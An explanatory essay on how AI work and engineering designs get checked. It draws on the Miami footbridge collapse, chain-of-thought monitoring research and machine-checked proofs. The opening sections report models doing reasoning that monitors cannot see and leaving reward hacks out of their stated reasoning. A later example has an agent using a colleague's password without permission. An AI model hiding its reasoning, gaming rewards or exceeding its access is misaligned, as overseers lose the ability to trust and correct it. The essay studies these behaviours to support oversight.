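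OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But the range of such tasks has grown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. Korbak and colleagues' point about working memory still holds for longer tasks, but it covers fewer tasks than when they wrote.

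Astra may also misbehave less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The drop reflects better behaviour if the monitors were equally able to catch both models. But to the extent that they relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that Astra didn't write about.

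In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report these measurements to the EU's AI Office instead.

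### How training affects the text

Part of the cause is that models are getting better at their basic task of predicting text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and colleagues, found that models better at prediction can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. The measures are indirect, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. A year earlier, OpenAI's study of two training runs found little harm from reinforcement learning but warned that larger runs might differ.

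Rewarding the reasoning text itself may lead a model to leave more of its reward hacks out of that text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that rewarded the reasoning and was not part of any released model. During the run, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones went from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run whose scoring excluded the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

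This conflicts with process supervision, the practice of rewarding a model for good reasoning steps, which Lightman and colleagues recommended partly for safety reasons. Such rewards can produce better arguments, but a model may also learn to leave out whatever the graders dislike, which makes its stated reasoning weaker evidence of how it reached its result. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but leave it open, because process supervision might improve a model's behaviour enough to outweigh the lost visibility. Developers might reasonably use process supervision for proofs, where readers can judge the steps without trusting the model, and avoid it when they need to know why a model acted.

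Training can also help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdicts. It improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's score while the model mostly fails to mention its shortcuts, and that a changed training procedure makes them more visible. Training a model to reason more briefly does not always do harm, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. But reasoning can be very informative about an answer and still omit one of its causes. For example, "B delivers sooner, so choose B" predicts the recommendation perfectly,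 whether or not the director's email influenced it.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

Deriving a result again doesn't depend on the stated reasoning being faithful. The planted hints pointed to wrong options, so a checker who solved the questions without the hints would catch many of the resulting errors, even if they didn't know the hints existed.

If the hint points to the right option, the two answers match and the check passes. Reading the chain of thought may not help much either. Cornish and Rogers, whose results Young summarises, gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This hardly matters for a single puzzle, but it does matter if the builder concludes from a run of right answers that the model can solve such puzzles without hints, and then relies on it where there are none.

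Comparing results also doesn't reveal side effects. Suppose an AI agent can't open the drawing that gives the beam's span, so it uses a colleague's password without permission, reads off 8 metres and correctly reports 80 kN·m. The checker who derives the moment again also gets 80 kN·m. A record of the agent's actions would show the login, and the chain of thought might show whether the agent knew it lacked permission.

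A second model can choose a steel supplier without seeing the director's email. If it chooses A, that may only mean the quotes are close. If it chooses B, the recommendation has some independent support, but the builder still doesn't know what led the first model to recommend B. A more direct test is to run the first model several times with the email and several times without it. If it recommends B only when the email is included, the email made the difference, regardless of the reasoning the model wrote.

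Someone reviewing a proof can ignore this question and needs only a text complete enough to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes roughly this standard, scoring texts on whether a person can understand them and whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer. When the text is the AI's report of what it did, the reviewer has to look for evidence outside the text. If an agent writes that it measured the span from a drawing, the record of its actions should show that it opened the drawing.

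## What each check costs, and what happens when it is cut short

Both kinds of check take time, and whoever pays for that time has a reason to want less of it. Florida's rules required another firm to verify the design of the Miami footbridge that collapsed in 2018, using different programs and processes. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) shows how that check came to leave out the part that failed.

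Florida International University wanted a footbridge over an eight-lane road beside its campus, and FIGG Bridge Engineers designed one for the contractor, MCM. The main span was a 174-foot concrete truss. A single row of upright and sloping members along the middle joined the deck to the canopy above. Investigators found no other bridge like it. If one of the critical connections failed, no other part of the bridge could carry the load.

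On 15 March 2018, the span fell 18.5 feet onto traffic waiting at a red light, five days after a crew had moved it into place. One worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured.

### Seven weeks and $61,000

FIGG had not included an outside checker in its price. Its quality plan assigned the independent review to another of its own offices. In June 2016 the state's transportation department told FIGG that a separate firm had to do the review, so FIGG asked for bids when the design was already under way.

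Louis Berger, an engineering firm, bid $110,000 and planned to take ten weeks. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort, but a day later it accepted $61,000 for the same scope of work. It also cut the time to seven weeks to suit FIGG's schedule.

Louis Berger built its own model with a different program, as the rule required. The model covered the finished bridge and gave the force in each member. It left out the joints where the members met the deck and canopy, and it left out the stages of construction, including the one in which the main span stood alone. The engineer who did the work told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreed budget and time did not cover it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract to exclude the joints.

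Louis Berger still certified that an independent review had verified the plans and that the plans met state and federal requirements, including the requirement to check the bridge during construction. It submitted its first certificate, for the foundations, three days before FIGG finalised the contract for the review.

Other safeguards failed too. In 2013 the state had rejected Louis Berger's application to work on complex concrete bridges, but a technical error put the firm on the state's online list of qualified reviewers, and FIGG didn't ask for the letter that would have shown whether the firm was qualified. The state also let FIGG submit its nearly complete plans without the reviewer's comments, and the state's manual did not explicitly require the reviewer to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had required this and a qualified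 firm had done the review.

### Why the joint failed

The failure began at the north end, where a sloping member, number 11, met the deck. A sloping member in compression pushes outwards as well as down, like the foot of a ladder leaning against a wall. At this angle, the outward push was about 1.6 times the downward one. The builders had cast the member on deck concrete that had already hardened, so the two could slide apart. Friction and the steel bars that crossed the joint resisted the sliding.

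With the values FIGG chose, the design code's formula for the joint's resistance comes to

*resistance* = 0.9 × (60 × *steel area* + *downward force*)

The area is in square inches and the forces are in kips, or thousands of pounds. The joint is strong enough if the resistance is greater than the outward push.

FIGG got both sides of this comparison wrong. It put the outward push at less than 1,000 kips, about 46% too low. It also overestimated the resistance by about 20%, mainly because it misused a safety margin. When designers calculate how hard a bridge's weight pushes on a part, they assume the bridge is 25% heavier than expected. But weight also helps this joint by pressing its surfaces together, and when calculating that benefit, the cautious assumption is that the bridge is lighter than expected.

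Suppose the weight presses on the joint with 1,000 kips. Federal engineers recommend counting only 900 towards the resistance, and regard 1,000 as the most anyone could justify. FIGG's method would count 1,250. It also included the weight of pedestrians, even though they might not be present.

The bars FIGG specified had a total area of 4.8 square inches, so they contributed 60 × 4.8 = 288 kips before multiplying by the reduction factor of 0.9. The federal engineers calculated that the joint needed about 13 square inches more, which would bring the total to nearly four times what FIGG specified.

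A reviewer who knew the code could have found the misused safety margin by reading FIGG's calculations. The figure for the outward push would have been harder to question, because it came from a computer model that FIGG had documented poorly. Even after the collapse, federal engineers couldn't identify the exact source of the error in that figure. They could only show that it was wrong by calculating it again.

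### The larger figure that FIGG did not use

Four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration modelled the bridge as it stood on the day it fell, each using a different software package. Their results for the outward push at the failed joint were 1,806, 1,816, 1,835 and 1,846 kips, a spread of about 2%.

They agreed less closely at the top of the same member, where their results ranged from 1,254 to 1,504 kips. A checker who allowed only a 5% difference would have had to investigate that spread. But FIGG's figure there was about 91% too low, so a checker with even a very loose tolerance would have caught it.

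Louis Berger may have needed only one more step to find the error. Its model gave the force along each member, and the outward push is the horizontal part of that force.

FIGG had even better evidence, because its own model of the finished bridge put the push at the joint at about 2,000 kips. Two other FIGG models put it below 1,000, and FIGG used only those two to design the joints. The 2,000-kip figure was for a later stage than the one at which the bridge fell, and the NTSB did not assess that model's accuracy. But a joint has to withstand the largest force on it at any stage, so FIGG needed a good reason to set the figure aside, and investigators could not find one.

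The concrete cracked at the joint on 24 February, when workers removed the temporary supports and the span first carried its own weight. The cracks grew for 19 days. FIGG's engineer in charge of the design repeatedly told the other firms that the cracks were not a safety concern.

On the morning of 15 March, the firm inspecting the construction asked for an independent review of the repair plan before work started. The engineer did not think one was necessary, because he saw the work as returning the bridge to an earlier condition. On his instructions, a crew began to retighten the steel rods inside member 11. This pressed the joint together, but because of the member's angle, every extra kip of downward force added 1.6 kips of outward push. The road stayed open, and the span fell that afternoon.

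A re-derivation can catch errors only in the parts it covers, and Louis Berger's did not cover the joint. The firm's original $110,000 bid included the joints, so the full check would probably have produced a second figure close to 2,000 kips. But a discrepancy helps only if someone acts on it. FIGG already had two figures that differed by a factor of two, and later it knew the joint was cracking. The state's procedure might have made an outside checker's figure harder to ignore, since FIGG would have had to answer the checker's comment in writing.

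### How many errors design checks catch

An inquiry into one collapse can't show how often checks work. In 1976, Matousek and Schneider published a study of about 800 structural failures from insurers' files, and concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them. Their sample still contains only failures, because insurers have no file on an error that a checker corrected on the drawing. Hindsight also makes it easier to say that a check would have found an error.

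In Australia in the 1980s, Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers planted errors in a set of wind-load calculations and had practising engineers check them. *Human error in structural reliability IV* compares the engineers' success with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. Stewart and Melchers found that existing mathematical models of checking were too simple.

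Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, developed separate models for self-checking, independent detailed checks and overview checks. The self-checking data came from engineering students reassessing their exam answers, which may be a poor guide to how professionals recheck their own designs.

*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) shows which errors the simplest kind of checking misses. Stewart simulated a designer working through the 11 steps of sizing a concrete beam, with error rates taken mostly from surveys. For example, a designer misread a table about 1.3% of the time. Whenever a result looked unreasonable, the simulated designer repeated the earlier steps.

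| Type of error | Errors per 1,000 designs before self-correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 205 | 27 |
| Reading a value from a chart | 18 | 2 |
| Reading a value from a table | 50 | 35 |
| Choosing from a ranked table | 12 | 12 |
| All | 285 | 76 |

Self-correction removed nearly three-quarters of the errors with almost no extra work. It worked well on calculations, where a misplaced decimal point can give an absurd result, but badly on tables, where the entry next to the right one usually looks plausible too. Errors involving tables went from about a fifth of all errors to about three-fifths of those that remained.

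The designer who took the floor beam's span from the neighbouring bay made a similar mistake. In the simulation, a beam depth seemed acceptable if it was within 50% of the correct one. The minimum depth is proportional to the span, so reading 6 metres instead of 8 would make the beam only 25% too shallow, and the designer wouldn't notice the error.

Stewart's simulation covers slips, such as misreading a table. It leaves out deliberate choices that turn out to be wrong, such as his example of choosing an unsuitable combination of loads. FIGG's misuse of the safety margin was closer to that kind of error, so the simulation provides little evidence about how well self-checking would work on it.

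### When another check stops paying

*Error control in member design* simulates the design of a steel roof beam. Checks improved the structure's reliability most when their efficiency, roughly the share of errors they remove, was between 0.6 and 0.9. Two separate checks were often enough to prevent nearly all failures caused by human error.

That finding depends on the second check catching errors that the first one missed. Suppose 10,000 designs contain 1,000 errors, and each check catches three-quarters of the errors that reach it. In the last column of this table, 100 of the errors come from a misconception that every checker shares, and the first check catches the same total as before.

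| Check | Errors caught if every error can be caught | Errors caught if 100 can't be |
|---|---|---|
| First | 750 | 750 |
| Second | 188 | 125 |
| Third | 47 | 21 |
| Fourth | 12 | 3 |
| Errors left after four checks | 4 | 101 |

Suppose that an error that gets through costs £100,000 on average and that checking a design costs £1,000, so each round of checks on all 10,000 designs costs £10 million. The first round saves £75 million. The second saves £18.8 million if the checkers have no shared misconception and £12.5 million if they do, so both rounds are worthwhile. The third is not, because it saves less than £5 million in either case. If the average error cost £1 million, a third round would be worthwhile in both cases, but a fourth would be worthwhile only if the checkers had no shared misconception.

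Researchers who included costs in their models reached similar answers. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that Andrzej Nowak put the best number of checks at one or two. *Optimization of structural design checking* found that thorough self-checking plus an overview check was the best strategy for a steel roof beam, and that one independent check was worth adding only if a failure would be catastrophic. This supports the practice of setting the level of checking by the consequences of failure.

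The benefit of a check by someone else can also be fairly modest. *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (de Haan, 2012) modelled the design of a concrete beam in an ordinary office building. In the model, adding normal supervision to self-checking cut the probability of structural failure by a factor of 2.4 to 4.0.

These figures come from models of familiar structural members, and the error rates behind them are uncertain. They are a reasonable guide to when routine checking is no longer worthwhile, but much weaker evidence about a new type of bridge, where the most dangerous error may be one that nobody thought to model.

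### Solving again or reviewing, for the same computing

AI checkers also cost money, mostly for computing. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed amount of computing is better spent on solving a problem many times or on solving it fewer times and reviewing each solution. For the first method, they took the model's most common answer. For the second, they had the model write several reviews of each solution and chose the solution with the best average verdict.

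In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, worked on 128 competition problems, and a version trained for checking reviewed its solutions. With 32 reviews per solution, reviewing matched the most common answer using only a quarter as many solutions. That makes reviewing look like a bargain, until the cost of the reviews is included:

*cost* = *S* × (1 + λ*V*)

Here *S* is the number of solutions, *V* is the number of reviews of each, and λ is the length of a review divided by the length of a solution. The researchers allowed reviews to be twice as long as solutions, so λ was 2. One solution with 32 reviews therefore took as much compute as 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 solutions without reviews.

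When both methods used the same small amount of computing, taking the most common answer did better than reviewing. Reviewing needed 8 times as much computing to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. Taking the most common answer stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so beyond that point more computing helped only with reviewing. Reviewing helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong, and solved up to 30% more of them.

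Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern with other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. But these models are now old, and essentially the same model wrote and reviewed each set of solutions, an arrangement Lu and colleagues found the least useful. Taking the most common answer also works only for answers a program can compare, such as numbers.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

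Another way to save money is to check only some of the work. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-4B, another small model, solved problems and then tested some of its own answers. It could substitute the answer back into the problem or solve the problem another way, so the check mixed reasoning review with re-derivation. A separate program predicted which answers a check was likely to repair.

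The table shows results on 500 competition problems. Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost.

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per problem | Right answers changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve once, with a short limit | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| Then check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Then check about half the answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
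| Solve once, with double the limit | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |

Checking about half the answers worked at least as well as checking all of them, and did less damage. But giving the model more room to solve the problem worked about as well as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens.

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, only 38 of the model's 1,319 attempts ran out of room before it finished. Checking raised accuracy on those attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%, but checking every finished attempt lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. Much of the benefit of checking therefore came from completing unfinished work. This helps explain why a simple rule based on signs such as whether the model had finished was almost as good as a trained model at choosing what to check.

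On a set of common-sense questions, checking every answer changed 5.9% of answers from right to wrong and only about 1.8% from wrong to right. A maker who checks the work and replaces the answer without saying so can therefore make it worse. If a checker only reports a disagreement, the original answer is still there for someone to examine.

Dip and colleagues recommend setting the limit for the first attempt before adding any checks. This is sensible advice for getting more right answers, but an overseer also needs to know which answers are wrong. If a model is right 76% of the time after a longer attempt, that figure doesn't show which 24% of its answers are wrong. Dip and colleagues accept that explicit checks can be worthwhile when someone needs a record of what the model tested.

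### When computing is cheap and people are busy

For much routine work, having another AI model solve a problem again now costs far less than an hour of an expert's time, and reading a solution can take an expert longer than that. The mathematicians who marked AI solutions for Pandit and colleagues needed over two and a half hours for each one. Repeating the work can be the more expensive check when it uses a lot of computing. If an AI agent has spent a week running an experiment, repeating it doubles the computing cost, while reading the report may take an afternoon.

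Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 calculations, 20 of them wrong, and an engineer has ten hours to check them. At half an hour each, she can check 20. If she picks them at random, she will find 0.4 errors on average, even if she catches every error in the calculations she checks.

Now a second model repeats all 1,000 calculations and disagrees with 60. The maker was wrong in 15 of these, and the second model was wrong in the other 45. If the engineer spends her ten hours on 20 of the disagreements, she will find 5 errors on average. Three-quarters of the disagreements are false alarms, but she still finds more than 12 times as many errors per hour as before.

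She would need another 20 hours to review the remaining 40 disagreements. A third model could sort them cheaply, but it might also side with the maker on some of the real errors. If her manager instead gives her three minutes per disagreement, she may start to assume the second model is wrong, since it usually is. The firm will then have paid for a re-derivation and ignored its results, as FIGG ignored its own larger figure.

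Cheap computing doesn't help her find the 5 errors on which the two models agree. They are among 940 matching results, so she would have to read 188 of those, on average, to find one. At half an hour each, that is 94 hours of work. Running the second model again would cost almost nothing, but it would probably give the same wrong answers.

A cheaper re-derivation could also cover more. Louis Berger's engineer left out the joints because nobody had agreed to pay for the time needed to analyse them. If a program could have done that analysis overnight, the fee would have been a poor reason to omit it. Someone would still have had to decide that the check should include the joints and the construction stages.

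### When no overseer can redo the work

Some AI work is too difficult for the people who must approve it to check, however much time they have. They can ask another AI model to derive the result again, but they can't settle a disagreement by working out the answer themselves. If the models agree, the overseers have to judge how likely it is that both made the same error, and they may not be able to do that either.

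An overseer who can't re-derive a whole result may still be able to re-derive part of it. For example, an engineer could have calculated the force on one wall of the Sleipner platform by hand. A partial check like this takes little effort and can expose a large error. But it gives little assurance about the parts it doesn't reach, and the overseer has to know enough to choose a useful part.

Another option is to have the maker do more of the work. If the maker supplies the factors 83 and 97, a checker who can't factor 8,051 can still multiply them to confirm the answer. For a harder claim, the overseer can ask for a machine-checked proof, which may take the maker far longer to write than an ordinary one but takes very little effort to verify. This works well when the maker is an AI model and the checker is a busy person. The person still has to read the statement that the model has proved,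 because a flawless proof could be about a 6-metre beam when the actual beam is 8 metres long.

When none of this is possible, the overseer depends on the checker's word, as Florida's transportation department did when it accepted Louis Berger's certificates. The department could have learned more by requiring Louis Berger to list everything its review had left out. That list would have had to include the joints, which Louis Berger had not checked. Reading such a list takes minutes, and nobody has to repeat the analysis.

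## Using both: order, separation and stakes

Re-derivation and reasoning review tend to miss different errors, so using both can catch more. How much checking a job deserves depends mainly on how much harm an error could do. CG 300 grades British bridges in roughly this way. A checker who does both needs to re-derive the result first, because they can no longer produce an independent answer once they have read the maker's argument.

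### One job, checked in order

Suppose a hospital changed its discharge process in July and asks an AI model whether fewer patients now return within 30 days. Before the change, 120 of 1,000 patients returned, or 12%. The hospital has records for 800 patients discharged between July and the end of December.

Someone other than the maker should read the brief before anyone starts calculating. The records stop on 31 December, so patients discharged in December have had less than 30 days to return. Any who return in January will count as successes. If the maker and the checker both trust the records, they will get too low a figure, and their agreement will hide the error. If the reader notices the problem first, the hospital only has to add the January records.

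The brief must also contain enough for someone else to redo the work. Naser (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, imagines two sets of documents for identical steel connections. With the first set, any competent engineer could reproduce the design from the stated assumptions and code references, without the machine-learning model. The second shows an engineer copying results from a vendor's website and spot-checking a few. Naser's concern is legal liability, but the first set is also a good standard for a brief. A brief is incomplete if the checker can't start without asking for the maker's working.

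The checker then works out the result and records it without seeing the maker's. In this example, the checker finds that 88 of the 800 patients returned, or 11%, while the maker reports 72, or 9%. Because the checker's figure is recorded first, nobody can later change it unnoticed.

The two sides' counts all match except the number of patients who returned after July. Whoever compares the counts can begin by telling each side only that this one differs. Each side then looks for its own mistake without knowing the other's number, so it can't adjust its work to match.

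The checker reads the maker's reasoning only now. The file format changed in July, and from then on the maker's program counted only patients who returned to the same hospital. Sixteen had gone to other hospitals, and adding them to the maker's 72 gives the checker's 88. An explanation should account for the whole difference. If the checker had found only 10 such patients, the results would still differ by 6, and at least one of them would contain another error.

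Reading to explain a discrepancy is also different from checking steps one by one. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he couldn't give any. He now assumes that a new proof is wrong until it convinces him otherwise.

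The evidence for this order is mixed and comes from experiments on parts of it. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants resisted wrong advice better when it came after a delay, but in Everett and colleagues' study, doctors scored no higher when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion.

### Who decides, and what agreement leaves open

If the maker and checker can't explain a difference, a third party has to decide. That person needs the authority to hold up the work and to reject both results, and shouldn't answer to whoever is responsible for the deadline. Requiring a written ruling with reasons also makes it harder to quietly set aside an awkward figure, as FIGG did in Miami. Another AI model can help look for the fault but shouldn't decide the outcome, since it may make the same mistake as the maker or checker.

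Deciding which figure is right can sometimes wait, because one of them is safe to use either way. A builder, for example, can make a beam strong enough for the larger of two bending moments. The hospital has no safe figure, because a mistaken belief in 9% may lead it to keep a procedure that does little, and a mistaken belief in 11% to drop a useful one.

Agreement leaves some risk too. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the maker and checker agree on 9,338 of 10,000 yes-or-no tasks, and both are wrong on 169 of those. The share of wrong results falls from 5% overall to 1.8% where the two agree. For important work, someone should therefore read the maker's reasoning even when the results match. The checker's answer is already on record, so the maker's argument can't influence it.

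That reader can concentrate on what both sides assumed. Suppose the maker corrects its program and both now report 11%. If the patients after July were younger on average, the rate might have fallen without the new procedure. The hospital could then wrongly credit the procedure, even though both sides calculated the right number.

### Solver Agent

In *Solver Agent*, the physicists Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) describe a system of language models that implements much of this sequence. It is built for long calculations and proofs, and they used it on problems in string theory. Before deriving anything, the main model has to write down how it interprets the problem, including the definitions, conventions and range of cases it means to cover. The system keeps this and all later work in a ledger, where each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on. A rejected step stays in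 the ledger alongside its replacement.

Two separate verifiers, each with its own instructions and computing tools, check the work. The step verifier sees only one entry and the entries it depends on. It restates the claim in its own words and checks whether those entries support it. Where possible, it also derives the result again by another route or tests it on special cases. If it rejects the step, the main model has to correct the step and redo any work that relied on it.

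The full-solution verifier receives the entire ledger, starts at the proposed answer and works back to the problem. It looks for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions, and recalculates some key quantities. The researcher doesn't receive the answer until this verifier accepts it, and any later change requires another review.

Because the step verifier sees only one step, the maker's overall argument is less likely to influence its verdict. But it can't detect a missing step, so the system also needs a verifier that sees the whole solution. The system's weak point is that the main model chooses which steps to send to the step verifier. If it fails to identify a step as important, only the full-solution verifier's spot checks might catch an error there. The maker and both verifiers can also run on the same underlying model, in which case they may make the same mistakes.

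The wording of the question also matters. Morgensztern and colleagues warn that a system asked to prove a false theorem may produce a flawed proof. For their main theorem, they asked the system under what conditions the conclusion would hold, without telling it which conditions they had in mind, and then compared its answer with their own conditions. Likewise, the hospital would do better to ask what share of patients returned than to ask the system to confirm that the rate fell to 9%.

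In the physicists' experience, the system was less likely than ordinary chat interfaces to claim results it didn't have, and better at finding errors and inconsistencies in their prompts. They don't report how many errors the verifiers caught or compare the system with the same models working without verifiers, so the benefit remains unmeasured. Someone could count the rejected steps in the sessions they published, but that wouldn't reveal the errors that both verifiers missed.

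Some results agreed with calculations by other methods. For one geometric space, the usual calculation of the Euler characteristic gives 22,770, and Solver Agent derived a correction for certain singular points that adds 6. A separate string theory calculation gives 1,898 for a quantity that should be a twelfth of the corrected figure, and 12 × 1,898 is 22,776. For another space, the corrected figure of 20,832 matched one from established software. These matches are better evidence for the correction than the verifiers' approval, because the methods are so different.

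### Machine-checked proofs

Morgensztern and colleagues stress that a verifier's approval is not a formal guarantee. A machine-checked proof, which is a third kind of check, provides one. The maker writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a beam able to resist 45 kN·m can withstand a moment of 80 kN·m, and writes this as "45 − 80 is at least 0". By default, Lean treats these as natural numbers, which can't be negative, and evaluates 45 − 80 as 0. The statement is then true, and Lean accepts a proof of it in which every step is valid, even though the beam is too weak.

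A theorem can similarly differ from its publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published result on the equations of fluid flow was narrower than the one it had announced. Anyone can run the proof through Lean, but only a reader who compares the theorem with the announcement will notice the difference.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether *n* yes-or-no questions can be answered in a way that satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition specifies answers to up to three of the questions and is satisfied if at least one of those answers is chosen. The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ combinations. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* greater than 0 such that every method needs at least about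 2ᶜⁿ steps.

Fortnow summarises the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, OpenAI's method takes 2 to the power of at most a constant times

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

steps. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any constant *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

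OpenAI released both a paper and a Lean proof, and the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the paper's stronger bound has to rely on the written argument.

Other checks followed quickly. Anthropic released its own proof, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler ones. OpenAI also arranged for three experts to verify and study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation.

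The simpler proofs are useful even when there is a Lean proof, because passing the kernel's check doesn't help anyone understand the result or work out what follows from it. For example, Fortnow points out that OpenAI's method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many choices that the faster method no longer helps. Researchers had also used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, but the problems may still be hard.

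Formal proofs can also require a lot of work on points that nobody doubts. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a classic proof that assumes a computer can combine some strings of bits quickly. This is so obvious that he didn't mention it when he presented the proof in 2025, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. In Lean, the author must also handle short inputs, for which one inequality in the proof fails. In a simple case, the proof requires *n*²/2ⁿ to be less than 1, but for *n* = 3 it is 9/8.

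#### The classification of finite simple groups

Writing a formal proof can also expose faults in an argument that mathematicians already accept. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, and the proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages.

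Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typing errors, missing conditions and errors in tables, but in 34 places they had to make noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list is complete.

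Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof depended on a false assertion. Axiom found counterexamples to the assertion, so it wrote a new proof. A checker who only asked whether the theorem was true would have agreed with the original author and missed the error. Anyone who reused the assertion elsewhere could still have reached false conclusions.

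Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report on the project's website, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that the new proof is 43.1 million lines long. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about four years to read it. It is reasonable to ask a specialist to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses instead, and to check Lean's list of the proof's assumptions to confirm that it includes no unproven statements beyond Lean's standard ones.

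This kind of check works only if the brief can be stated formally. Lean could verify the hospital's arithmetic, but not that its records include every patient who returned.

### Spending a limited budget

Most overseers don't have the resources to run the full sequence on every job. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of 1,000 jobs are wrong, that an overseer has the resources for 200 re-derivations, and that a review takes a tenth of the resources of a re-derivation. Suppose also that reviewers miss 40% of errors and re-derivation misses 34%, the break-even figure for yes-or-no questions in the earlier example, so review is the slightly worse check on any single job.

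*errors caught* = *jobs checked* × *share wrong* × (1 − *miss rate*)

The table's figures depend on the assumptions that high-stakes jobs are wrong as often as the others and that re-derivation catches 66% of the errors a reviewer has missed. The figures for the plan with two reviews also depend on the assumption that the second reviewer catches a quarter of the errors the first one missed.

| Plan | Cost, in re-derivations | Errors caught, out of 50 | Errors caught in the 100 highest-stakes jobs, out of 5 |
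|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derive 200 jobs at random | 200 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Review every job | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Review every job, re-derive the 100 highest-stakes ones | 200 | 31.3 | 4.3 |
| Review every job twice | 200 | 35 | 3.5 |

Re-deriving a random sample of jobs catches few errors because it leaves four-fifths of the jobs unchecked. Reviewing every job catches more than four times as many errors at half the cost, and would still catch more if reviewers missed as many as 86% of them. Some reviewers do miss that many, as GPT-4.1 did with olympiad proofs.

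Re-deriving the 100 highest-stakes jobs uses the other half of the budget and catches 1.3 more errors, while a second review of every job catches 5 more. On average, only 0.5 of those 5 errors are in high-stakes jobs. Re-derivation is the better use of the money if a high-stakes error does more than about five and a half times as much harm as an ordinary one.

That result depends on the two reviewers having similar blind spots. If the second reviewer caught 60% of the errors that the first one missed, the second review would find 12 more errors, 1.2 of them in high-stakes jobs. Re-derivation would then be worthwhile only if a high-stakes error were about 90 times as bad as an ordinary one. Before choosing re-derivation, an overseer should find out whether a second reviewer would catch errors that the first one misses.

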